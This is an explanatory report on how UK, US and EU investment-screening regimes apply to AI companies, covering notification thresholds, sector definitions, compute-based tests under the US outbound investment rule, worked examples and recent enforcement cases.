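# How the UK, the US and the EU screen investment in artificial intelligence

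## How does each system review an investment, and how often does it intervene?

Investment screening is government review of an investment for risks to national security or, in the European Union, to security or public order. The government can approve a deal, attach conditions to it or block it, and can sometimes unwind a deal that has closed. The United States has the oldest of the three systems. In 1975, President Gerald Ford set up the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury. A 2018 law, FIRRMA, extended the committee's powers to some investments that do not give the investor control. The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act) came into force in January 2022.

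European Union member states screen investments under their own national laws, and the EU has no screening office of its own. A 2019 EU regulation sets a framework for exchanging information about the deals they examine. Its replacement, Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 (the EU Screening Regulation), is in force but applies only from 17 January 2028.

All of these laws cover many industries, defence and energy among them, and AI companies fall under them alongside the rest.

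### What governments fear

Much of an AI company's value is in its model weights (the numbers adjusted during training), source code and training data, which are files that can be sent abroad in an afternoon. A new owner can order the transfer, and a minority shareholder with a board seat may learn enough to copy the work. Governments also worry about supply. If an army depends on a company's software, a buyer that closes the product line or moves it abroad may leave the army without a replacement. The owner of a company that serves an intelligence agency might also learn about the agency or press the managers to change what they deliver.

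The conditions that the UK government attaches to deals match these worries fairly closely. According to the law firm Katten, they include requirements on supply, information-security controls and limits on the transfer of intellectual property or data. The European Commission's *Fifth Annual Report on the screening of foreign direct investments* (2025) gives the reasons the Commission examined certain manufacturing deals more closely in 2024. Critical technologies accounted for 49% of the reasons, critical infrastructure for 26%, the supply of critical inputs for 20% and access to sensitive information for 5%. The share for sensitive information would probably be higher for AI developers than for these manufacturers.

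### The United Kingdom

Suppose a fund from Singapore agrees to buy 30% of a private company that develops AI models, and the shares come with a seat on the board. If the company is British, the fund's lawyers first check whether it works in one of the 17 sensitive areas specified in UK regulations, which include AI. Anyone who buys a large enough stake in a company active in one of these areas must notify the Investment Security Unit (ISU), the team of officials that runs reviews, and wait for approval before completing the deal.

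The duty arises when the buyer's share of the equity or the votes rises above 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. It also arises when the buyer gains enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the company's affairs. At 30%, the fund has crossed the lowest threshold, so it must notify.

A British fund would have to do the same, because the UK duty to notify applies to buyers of every nationality. CFIUS and the EU regulation concern foreign investors, and this is the main difference in design between the three systems. The UK duty also currently covers some reorganisations within a single corporate group. The government said in July 2026, in the press release for its latest annual report, that it intends to exempt these (Cabinet Office, *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth*, 2026).

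The government can also "call in" a deal that nobody has to notify, which means deciding to examine it in depth. This power covers any deal that gives the buyer "material influence" over a company's policy, a term from British merger law. A holding well under 25% can meet that test if it comes with board seats or other rights. The power also covers assets, including land, equipment and intellectual property, and the Act gives source code, algorithms and databases as examples. The government could therefore review a licence to use a model's weights, even if no shares change hands.

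Buyers in such cases can notify voluntarily to get an answer in advance. If they don't, the government can call the deal in within six months of learning of it, but no later than five years after completion. The five-year limit does not apply to a buyer who ignored a duty to notify.

The ISU took 11 working days on average to accept a notification in 2025-26, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). Once it accepts one, the government has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. A call-in opens a further 30 working days of assessment. The government can add 45 more, and after that it needs the buyer's agreement to continue. The assessment period pauses while the parties answer formal demands for information. Without pauses or agreed extensions, the process can take up to 105 working days from acceptance, or about five months.

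The UK minister can call in a deal only if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security. After the review, the minister can make a final order imposing conditions on the deal, prohibiting it or unwinding it, but only if they find on the balance of probabilities that the risk exists and consider the order necessary and proportionate. The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) explains that the government must publish notice of every final order. The government has no duty to publish anything about an individual deal before then.

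If a buyer completes a notifiable deal without approval, the deal is legally void. The buyer also commits an offence punishable by up to five years in prison, and a business faces a civil fine of up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Buyers who discover the mistake afterwards can apply for retrospective validation. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) records 42 such applications in the year, alongside 1,135 mandatory notifications and 147 voluntary ones.

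It is currently a little unclear which minister takes the decision. The Act gives the power to "the Secretary of State", which in British law can mean any minister of that rank. The ISU moved from the business department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, in 2023. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would move the unit again, to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), which announced the move, does not name the minister who will decide. The secretary of state who heads the renamed department is the obvious candidate, but that is an inference from the move. The move will also place the officials who examine deals for security risks in a department whose job is to promote business.

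### The United States

For a US company, lawyers first ask whether the buyer is foreign, then what the buyer would get from the deal. CFIUS has long been able to review deals that give a foreign investor control of a US business. Its regulations, 31 CFR Part 800, define control as the power to decide important matters for the company and set no fixed ownership threshold.

FIRRMA let CFIUS review some investments that don't give the investor control, but only in a "TID US business", one that deals with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a part in substantive decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data. The Singaporean fund gets a board seat, so CFIUS could review its 30% stake in a TID US business whether or not that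 stake amounts to control.

Even so, the fund may not have to file anything, because filing with CFIUS is voluntary except in two situations. The first is when the company makes or develops critical technologies that it would need a US licence to export to the investor. The second is when a foreign government holds 49% or more of the investor and the investor acquires 25% or more of the votes in a TID US business. In both situations the parties must file at least 30 days before completion, subject to some exemptions. The maximum fine for failing to file is $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. The maximum fine for providing false information is $5 million per violation.

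All other parties may close a deal without filing, at their own risk. CFIUS can open a review of a completed deal on its own initiative, and its power to do so never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out. The British government usually loses the power to review an unnotified deal after five years. In the United States, parties can get similar protection only by filing. Once CFIUS clears a deal, it has a "safe harbor", which means that neither the committee nor the President will reopen it unless, for example, the parties misstated something material or broke a security agreement.

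Parties can file either a short declaration or a full notice, as CFIUS describes in its annual report to Congress for 2025. The committee must respond to a declaration within 30 days. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review itself, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion on the declaration alone. In that last case, the parties can still close the deal, but without the safe harbor.

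A notice, the long form of filing, starts a review of up to 45 days. An investigation of up to 45 more days can follow, with one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. Deals that involve critical infrastructure or control by a foreign government go to investigation unless officials determine that they will not impair national security.

CFIUS can negotiate or impose conditions, known as mitigation, but it cannot permanently prohibit a deal. Only the President can do that, and must decide within 15 days and announce the decision publicly. All these periods together come to 120 calendar days. The process can take longer in practice, because parties who run out of time often withdraw the notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. In 2025, gaps in government funding also paused the deadlines for more than 120 days in total.

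### The European Union

Each EU member state decides which investments to screen, which deals must wait for approval, how long the review lasts and what the penalties are. In France, for example, a non-EU investor needs the economy minister's authorisation before acquiring more than 25% of the votes in an unlisted French company that carries on a listed sensitive activity. The ministry has 30 business days for an initial review and 45 more if it wants to consider conditions. If the investor proceeds without authorisation, the deal is void and the investor risks a fine of up to twice the amount invested, or more if the investor is large.

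The European Commission reviews deals alongside the national authorities. When a member state formally screens a deal, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. The Commission makes a preliminary assessment within 15 calendar days. If it wants to go further, it requests more information and has 20 calendar days from receiving it to issue an opinion. The opinion is confidential and non-binding, and it can recommend measures to the screening state. Of the 477 cases that member states notified in 2024, the Commission closed 92% at the preliminary stage and issued an opinion in fewer than 2%.

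The new EU regulation leaves screening decisions with the member states. The Council, which represents their governments, adopted it on 8 June 2026. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026), every member state must have a screening mechanism that covers a common minimum of sensitive sectors and technologies, including AI. The regulation is dated 17 June 2026 and entered into force on 16 July. Romania Insider's *The European Union strengthens FDI screening* describes an 18-month transition.

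The common minimum and the treatment of EU subsidiaries are bigger changes than the duty to have a mechanism, because the last states without a screening law adopted one in 2025. Suppose the Singaporean fund buys the French company through a Luxembourg holding company. In Xella, a 2023 case about a Hungarian gravel producer, the EU's Court of Justice held that the 2019 regulation does not in general cover purchases by a company established in the EU, even if its owners are foreign. Some states screened such deals anyway under their own laws. From January 2028, all member states will have to cover foreign investments made through an EU subsidiary.

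### How often governments intervene

The newest official figures were all published in the second half of 2026. The Commission published its sixth annual report, which covers 2025, on 14 October 2026. *Foreign Investment Control in France and in the European Union*, by the law firm Gide, sets out the report's main results.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures from | Cabinet Office | CFIUS | Gide, on the Commission's report |
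| Period | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Cases | 1,324 notifications | 140 declarations, 207 notices | 4,773 applications and own-initiative cases |
| Closer examination | 60 call-ins | 114 investigations | formal screening of some cases |
| Conditions | 8 final orders | mitigation in 15 cleared notices | 9% of outcomes after formal screening |
| Blocked | 1 final order | 2 presidential decisions, not necessarily prohibitions | about 1% of outcomes after formal screening |

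In each system, most deals go through without intervention. The UK government reviewed 1,220 notifications and cleared 95.6% of them without a call-in, and it met the 30-working-day limit every time. It also called in six deals that nobody had notified, according to Bristows' *NSIA report no 5*. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* records nine final orders, down from 17 the year before, although notifications rose by 16%. CFIUS cleared 67% of its cases within the 30 days for a declaration or the first 45 days for a notice, not counting days when funding gaps paused the review period.

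Dividing interventions by cases is a poor way to rank the three systems by strictness, because each government counts something different. The British total includes British buyers and internal reorganisations, which increase the number of harmless cases. The American total consists largely of deals that the parties chose to submit, presumably because they saw some risk. It also counts some deals more than once. Parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices and filed 51 of those again, 37 of them within the same year. A deal that starts as a declaration and continues as a notice can also be counted twice.

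The EU total combines figures from 27 national systems that define a case differently. Some states filter out ineligible deals before formal screening and others only afterwards. Sweden reported so many cases in 2024 that it lowered the EU-wide share of formally screened cases to 41%. The European Commission calculates that the share would have been 67% without Sweden. A takeover of a group with subsidiaries in several states can also be counted once in each state.

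Rates of intervention vary widely within the EU. By Gide's account, France attached conditions to 49% of the authorisations it gave in 2025 for deals within the scope of its law, compared with 9% of outcomes across the EU. In the US, the count of formal decisions understates how often the government intervenes. The parties to ten of the withdrawn notices abandoned their deals, some for commercial reasons and others because CFIUS saw no acceptable remedy or because the parties refused the one it proposed.

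Figures on investors' origin also need care. Three of the nine British final orders involved buyers with links to China, more than for any other country except the UK. A deal can have several buyers, so an order that counts as British may also involve a foreign partner. In the United States, Chinese investors filed more notices in 2025 than investors from any other country, according to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). But they were involved in only eight of the 166 deals where the target held critical technologies, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report to Congress*. Investors from allied countries such as Japan and France dominated those deals. In the EU's information exchange, American investors accounted for 40% of the cases in 2024, British investors for 11%, and investors from China and Hong Kong for 9%.

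## Which AI companies and deals does each system cover?

The UK lists AI as a sensitive sector but covers only software meant for certain uses. The US has no AI category, so an AI company comes under the stricter CFIUS rules only if it deals in export-controlled items, certain personal data or critical infrastructure. The EU's new regulation covers work on general-purpose AI models only if they are among the most capable or are suited to defence or space. The same investment can therefore need approval under one system and no filing under another.

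### The British sector definition

The UK's 2021 notification regulations describe each of the 17 sensitive areas in its own schedule. *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence* (2021) defines AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to pursue a specific objective by perceiving its environment through data, interpreting the data with processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and making recommendations, predictions or decisions.

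Almost any machine-learning product fits that description, so coverage depends mainly on purpose. A company is covered only if it researches AI, or develops or produces goods, software or technology that use it, for at least one of the three purposes in *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence*: advanced robotics, cyber security, and identifying or tracking objects, people or events.

The law firm Slaughter and May treats the definition of AI and the purpose as two separate steps. Its summary joins the three parts of the definition with "and/or", but the regulations use "and", so a product must do all three things to count as AI. A company that relied on the summary might therefore notify a deal unnecessarily.

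The purpose limit has some odd results. A start-up whose cameras count shoppers falls under the schedule because it tracks people. A company that trains a large language model falls under it only if the work serves one of the listed purposes. Many such developers now work on cyber security, which is a listed purpose, and would struggle to argue that the schedule doesn't cover them. The developer of a model for drafting contracts might well fall outside the schedule, however capable the model is. The government could still call in a purchase of that company, because its call-in power isn't limited to particular sectors.

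### The planned revision

To try to fix this, the government opened a consultation on 22 July 2025 on new sector definitions, including a redrafted AI schedule. The draft dropped companies that only use off-the-shelf AI in their internal processes. It added companies whose work developing AI systems improves what AI can do, speeds up computation or produces technology that consumers cannot get. Condition A covered making, changing and using AI systems, and Condition B covered testing them.

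Of the 41 responses, 25 commented on the AI schedule. The UK Government's response document, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), reports broad support for the changes but also complaints that the draft still covered routine, low-risk business. Respondents wanted Condition A to apply only to functional changes to a system, not small technical alterations. They suggested limiting Condition B to sensitive work such as safety and security testing of frontier models.

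Some respondents also asked for a threshold based on computing power. A number would be easier to check than a phrase like "improves capabilities", and it would exempt thousands of small software firms. But a system that tracks people or vehicles takes far less computing power to train than a leading chatbot, so a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses would probably also exempt some of the surveillance and targeting companies that the current schedule was written to cover. The changes the government announced did not include a threshold.

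On 12 March 2026, the UK government announced a schedule focused on companies that create or modify AI systems. It will no longer cover most companies that only use AI, including those that license it from someone else. It will also exclude companies that make certain modifications or run tests as part of routine deployment. The government said it would reconsider which kinds of testing directly affect national security.

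The changes need new regulations, which the government promised to put before Parliament later in 2026. The legislation was still pending in late September, according to Dan Spacie's commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*. The UK Government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined* confirms that the existing rules apply until the new ones take effect. The 2021 schedule therefore still appears to be the law in December 2026.

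### How an AI company becomes a TID US business

CFIUS's regulations do not list AI as a critical technology. That category comes mainly from two export control lists, the State Department's list of military items and large parts of the Commerce Department's list of civilian items with military uses. It also includes "emerging and foundational technologies" that Commerce controls under a 2018 law. Commerce named AI that year as a field where it might find such technologies, but it later controlled particular items instead of the whole field.

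One of these items, a type of software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial imagery, is close to the tracking purpose in the British schedule. Commerce listed it in January 2020 and required a licence to export it anywhere except Canada. The listing was temporary, and Commerce has had to renew it several times.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would also have made the unpublished weights of the largest AI models a controlled item. Its new entry, 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

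However, only a formal rule can remove an entry from the list, not an announcement. This is awkward for investors because CFIUS's definition of critical technology depends on what the list contains, not on whether Commerce enforces it. A company with a model of that size would have to check the current text of 4E091 before concluding that it has no critical technology. If no such entry applies, the weights of a commercial model do not generally make its developer a critical technology company.

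AI companies may qualify more often through the personal data they hold. The regulations cover ten categories of identifiable data, including health records, location data and biometric templates such as faceprints. In general, a company qualifies if it holds such data on more than a million people, or if it tailors its products to US security agencies or their staff. An AI company can also qualify through critical infrastructure, such as submarine cables and power plants, but AI developers seldom own such infrastructure.

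Under the export licence test, a filing is compulsory if exporting the product to the investor would require a licence, even if nothing leaves the country. The test also applies to anyone who holds 25% or more of the investor's votes. Whether a licence is needed depends on the investor's nationality as well as the product, so a Chinese fund might have to file for a stake that a Canadian fund could buy without filing.

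Some licence exceptions remove the duty, including a widely used one for encryption. The encryption exception matters for AI companies because ordinary commercial software often contains encryption that puts it on the Commerce list.

### The EU's entry on AI

Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) defines an AI system broadly, closely following the definition in the EU's AI Act of 2024. It then narrows its AI coverage to technology or know-how used for two groups of models and systems. The first group is general-purpose models and systems "suitable for the development of space or defence application". The second is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and the systems based on them.

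The AI Act defines the terms for the models. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. It has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American rule on weights.

An ordinary general-purpose model is probably covered only if it is suitable for space or defence uses. The drafting is ambiguous, and the words on space and defence could instead apply only to systems based on general-purpose models. Every general-purpose model would then be covered, but there would have been little point in listing models with systemic risk separately. The "suitable" test is easy to meet, since a general-purpose model that can write code or analyse images might be suitable for defence work even if its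 developer has no military customers.

A neural network built solely to guide missiles, however, is not general-purpose, so the AI entry does not cover it. Its developer would probably still need screening, because the regulation also covers companies that develop, produce or sell items on the EU's export control lists of military and dual-use goods.

The AI entry applies to companies that research or develop the technology. It does not cover a hospital or bank that only uses a large model. It also does not cover a foreign company that opens a new AI laboratory in the EU, because the regulation does not require prior approval for new establishments.

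Member states may also screen other sectors, require approval for new establishments and set their own voting thresholds. Until 17 January 2028, their national lists alone determine which AI deals need approval.

### A worked example: from 20% to 30%

Suppose the Singaporean fund buys 20% of a private firm that develops its own AI software for tracking objects, and gets a seat on the board. A year later it raises its stake to 30%. Assume that the shares carry ordinary voting rights and that no government owns the fund.

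| Where the firm is based | 20% and a board seat | Increase to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No duty to notify, but the government can call the deal in if the fund gains material influence | The fund must notify and wait for approval |
| United States | CFIUS can review the deal if the firm is a TID US business; filing is compulsory only if exporting the firm's technology to the fund would need authorisation | No new percentage threshold; the parties check for control, new rights and export authorisation |
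| France | Usually no authorisation | The fund needs authorisation if the firm's work is on the French list |
| Any EU state from January 2028 | The fund needs authorisation if the firm is in the common minimum scope and the stake gives the fund an effective part in its management | The same test, subject to national voting thresholds |

The British answer is the easiest to reach because the schedule lists tracking objects as one of its purposes. The board seat matters at 20% because the fund might not have material influence without it. Even if the government cleared that first purchase, the fund would have to notify it of the second, because crossing 25% is a separate event. The answer at 30% could change if the firm only installed another company's tracking software. Under the current schedule, lawyers would have to decide whether that counts as developing or producing something that uses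 AI. The planned schedule would usually exclude such a firm.

In the US, CFIUS's power to review the deal and the duty to file depend mostly on what the software tracks. Software that tracks pallets in a warehouse probably needs no export licence for Singapore. If it needs none and the firm holds no sensitive data, CFIUS can review the 20% stake only if the stake gives the fund control. Software designed for a missile would be on the State Department's list, and the parties would have to file before the first purchase. If the software recognises faces and the firm holds facial templates for more than a million people, CFIUS can review the board seat, but filing is voluntary.

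Whether a filing is compulsory also depends on who owns the fund. If the government of Singapore held 49% of the fund, the increase to 30% would take the fund past 25% of the votes and make a filing compulsory for any TID US business. If the fund is a partnership, only the government's share of the general partner counts. A state that is just a passive investor in the fund does not trigger this rule.

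Within the EU, whether a deal is covered depends on the country as well as the product. Rules that Germany introduced in 2021 require notification of stakes of 20% or more in companies with listed sensitive technologies, including certain AI products that can be used to monitor people. The fund's first purchase could therefore need approval in Germany but not in France.

From 2028 the parties will also have to check what kind of model the tracking software uses. The AI entry does not cover a small network trained only to follow vehicles, but it may cover the same product built on a large general-purpose model, particularly if the firm could sell it to an army.

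### AI deals in practice

AI makes up a modest part of British filings. It ranked fifth among sectors for mandatory notifications in 2022-23 and fell out of the top five in the next two years, according to Mondaq's *The year in review*. Among deals the government called in during 2024-25, AI was the fifth most common sector, behind defence, military and dual-use goods, advanced materials, and energy, according to Mondaq's *Developing trends from the latest annual report*.

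Many of the AI deals that officials examined closely were cleared. The Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) links AI to 29% of the 35 decisions to take no further action after a call-in, or about ten deals. AI was not among the three leading sectors for final orders that year. The numbers are small, and one deal can count under several sectors, such as defence and AI. Spacie's commentary for RUSI, written after the 2025-26 figures came out, does not include AI among the sectors that feature heavily in escalated cases every year.

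The first deal that the UK government blocked under the NSI Act involved machine vision. In July 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision-sensing technology called SCAMP to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company. SCAMP processes images on the camera sensor itself, so it is fast and uses little power. The government was concerned that the technology has both military and civilian uses and could help build capabilities that threaten the UK. The deal involved only a licence to intellectual property and no shares, so the duty to notify did not apply, and a system limited to company takeovers would not have covered it.

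CFIUS does not publish its cases, so the best-documented ones are those that companies had to disclose to their investors. Cerebras, a Californian maker of AI chips, disclosed in its 2024 prospectus that it had filed a voluntary notice with CFIUS about selling shares to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. The companies then changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares and asked to withdraw the notice because they believed CFIUS no longer had jurisdiction. The review still helped delay Cerebras's stock market listing. In March 2025 the company announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

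The Cerebras case shows how much the rights attached to a stake matter in the American system. It also shows that a voluntary filing can harm the companies involved. Because Cerebras makes hardware, its case is weak evidence of how CFIUS would treat a company whose main asset is a model.

### Named sectors or export control lists?

The British approach is easier to understand at first reading, because a founder can find the words "cyber security" in the schedule. Its broad terms are harder to interpret. "Events", for example, might include anything from a burglary to a suspicious bank payment. Across all sectors, the Cabinet Office identified 60 cases in 2024-25 in which buyers had completed a notifiable deal without approval. Some of those buyers may not have known about the law, but with that many cases, plenty of them probably struggled to tell when it applies.

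Export control lists are more precise but harder to use. They describe products by technical characteristics, so an engineer can often tell whether a product meets them. However, a young software company that has never sold abroad may not have classified its products. It then has to do so during a funding round and repeat part of the work for each foreign investor.

Naming sectors also brings in more harmless deals. The planned British changes may not reduce the number much. The government estimated that its original proposals for all sectors would lead to between 35 more and 10 fewer notifications a year, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). Part of that range comes from the AI draft, which dropped users of AI but added developers that the current schedule misses. The estimate predates the further narrowing of March 2026, so there may be slightly fewer notifications than estimated. Mills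 & Reeve, another law firm, welcomed the narrower AI definition in principle.

The US system spares most AI companies a compulsory filing but leaves larger gaps in coverage. If a powerful commercial model contains nothing on a control list and its developer holds little sensitive data, CFIUS cannot review a foreign investor's purchase of a minority stake and a board seat. The largest developers probably hold enough user data, or sell enough to security agencies, to be covered anyway, but smaller laboratories with valuable research might not.

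Neither method has kept up well with AI. The British government published a review of its sector definitions in December 2024 and was still preparing the amendments 21 months later. The US Commerce Department can change its list much faster, but its control on model weights lasted only four months before the next administration rejected it. Both problems make it hard for companies to plan funding rounds.

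On paper, the EU may be the slowest to change which AI companies its system covers. The Commission can update the annexes on EU projects and on technologies relevant to risk assessments by itself, but changing the AI entry in Annex I takes a new law, and the first formal evaluation is not due until January 2031. The Commission can partly get around this because the entry relies on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, and the AI Act lets the Commission adjust the computing threshold in that definition. If it raised the threshold to lighten the AI Act's burden on developers, it could also remove some of them from mandatory investment screening.

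## What happens when the money flows out to foreign AI companies?

Of the three, only the United States has a dedicated programme for outbound investment, meaning investment abroad by a country's own people and companies. Since 2 January 2025 it has banned some American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies and required investors to report others. The UK can stop some outbound deals under the NSI Act. The EU has so far asked its member states to study the risks.

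### Why the US restricts its own investors

Besides providing money, the partners of a good venture capital fund find engineers for a start-up, introduce customers and advise the founders, and the fund's name helps attract the next investor. The U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) calls this help "intangible benefits". The Chinese government can compel private firms to hand over technology, and officials feared that Chinese companies would use the help to speed up work on weapons, surveillance and cyber operations. Export controls don't stop an American fund from paying the engineers at a Chinese laboratory, even when they bar American companies from selling it chips.

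On 9 August 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which declared a national emergency and told the Treasury to write rules for outbound investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The order named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only "country of concern". The Treasury consulted twice, received about 100 comment letters and published its final rule in November 2024.

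Some commenters asked the U.S. Treasury to drop the duty to report deals, since reporting a deal doesn't stop it. The Treasury kept the duty to learn how much American money was going into these technologies. Another commenter argued that the President's emergency powers do not extend to the sharing of information, and that the rule was an attempt to control access to expertise and contacts. The Treasury replied that the rule regulates only transactions. Under this rule, an investor who may not buy 5% of a Chinese laboratory can therefore still introduce its founders to customers and engineers, if no investment comes with the introductions.

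### Which investors and deals the rule covers

The rule, 31 CFR Part 850, applies to "US persons", which the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) defines as US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. US persons must also report notifiable deals by foreign entities they control and take all reasonable steps to prevent those entities from making banned ones. An American director of a foreign fund may not approve a banned deal on the fund's behalf, but the fund can go ahead if the director stays out of the decision.

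The rule covers investment in companies that have a link to China and work on a covered technology. A company has that link if it is registered in China, has its headquarters or principal place of business there, or is at least half owned by Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies. A start-up in Singapore would have that link if its founders were Chinese citizens who held 60% of the shares. The rule also covers some parent companies that earn or spend most of their money through such firms.

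Covered transactions include buying shares, making convertible loans, forming joint ventures, building a new AI laboratory in China and taking a stake in a foreign fund that is likely to invest there. The exceptions include publicly traded shares, index funds and passive commitments of up to $2 million to a private fund. These exceptions fit the rule's rationale fairly well, because someone who buys a few listed shares does not help to run the company. Investors lose them if they obtain rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders.

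Investors work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, notifiable or outside the rule, because the Treasury does not review and clear each deal the way CFIUS and the ISU do. They may not make a banned investment unless the Treasury grants an exemption in the national interest. They can make a notifiable investment without approval, but must report it within 30 days after completion.

The duties depend on what the investor knew or could have found out through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". Several commenters pointed out that such inquiries are difficult in China and asked the Treasury to guarantee that investors who took certain steps would not be penalised. The Treasury refused, but promised to consider all the circumstances. The maximum civil fine is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years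 in prison, and the Treasury can force an investor to sell a banned stake.

### The AI tests and the compute thresholds

The rule bans investment in a Chinese AI developer that designs a system exclusively for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or intends a system for one of these uses. It also bans investment if training the system took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^24 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The lower threshold presumably reflects the fear that such models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

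Below those limits, an American must report the investment if training the system took more than 10^23 operations, the lowest of the figures the Treasury had proposed, according to the National Law Review. Americans must also report investments in smaller systems designed for purposes such as military use or surveillance, or intended by the developer for cyber security, digital forensics, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) or the control of robots. If the developer is on certain US government blacklists, a deal that would otherwise only have to be reported is banned.

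The rule has no formula for counting operations. Engineers usually estimate the number as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Calculating how to correct the model takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

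Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24, operations, which is 63 times the threshold for notice but below the threshold for a ban. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold for a ban. The table assumes that the developer is Chinese and on no blacklist, and that no exception applies.

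| Model | Estimated compute | General commercial use | Intended for mass surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10^22 | No duty | Banned |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Notify | Banned |
| The same, trained mainly on biological sequences | 6.3 × 10^24 | Banned | Banned |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Banned | Banned |

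If the developer of the smallest model intended it to control robots, the investor would have to notify.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the estimate then counts only that fraction. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold for a ban. It was among the strongest Chinese models at the time, but based on compute alone, an investment in its developer would only have had to be reported.

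A Chinese bank that fine-tunes someone else's model for its own staff generally does not count as a developer, but a start-up that substantially modifies a model and sells the result does. If the original model took more than 10^25 operations to train, an investment in the start-up is probably banned, even if its modifications took very little computing.

### The first fine

The U.S. Treasury had received about 100 notifications by October 2026, about 21 months after its outbound investment rule took effect (*Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, 2026). The British government received about 110 a month under the NSI Act in 2025-26. The low U.S. number could mean that the rule deterred investors, that few of them wanted to buy into Chinese AI and chip companies anyway, or that some did not report, and the count alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

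At least one investor failed to report an investment. On 7 October 2026 the Treasury announced a $200,000 fine against Amidi, the parent of the organisation that runs the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center. According to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), in April 2025 a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi could have made the investment legally by filing a form. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment Security* (2026) dates the penalty itself to July.

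The fine was more than twice the investment. Treasury officials found the deal by monitoring the market themselves, so investors can't count on small deals by foreign subsidiaries going unnoticed.

### The COINS Act and the proposed ban

The programme originally rested on emergency powers and an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. The COINS Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, gives it a statutory basis. The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the list of countries, along with Venezuela while it remains under the Maduro regime, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

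The law also adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the technologies it covers. The law firm Pillsbury describes both as new, although the existing rule already bans investment in developers of some supercomputers. The types of transaction covered change little, and Covington (2025) calls the old and new definitions "essentially identical".

The Act drops the test based on where a parent company earns or spends its money and relies on 50% ownership instead. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) says this is unlikely to matter much in practice. Investors may benefit more from a new process, described in Latham & Watkins's *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025), for asking the Treasury for confidential feedback on a planned deal. The Act also signals changes to the exceptions.

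None of this applies yet. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, and the existing ones stay in effect until then, as the law firm Steptoe explains. The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December.

For AI, the proposal goes much further than the present rule. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), it would ban investment in a covered company that develops any AI system, which the Treasury now calls a "super intelligence" or "SI" system. It would remove the compute thresholds and the lists of uses, so the ban would cover all four models in the table and the software in a robot or a self-driving car. Amidi's investment in Noematrix, which was legal but unreported, would probably have been illegal under the proposal.

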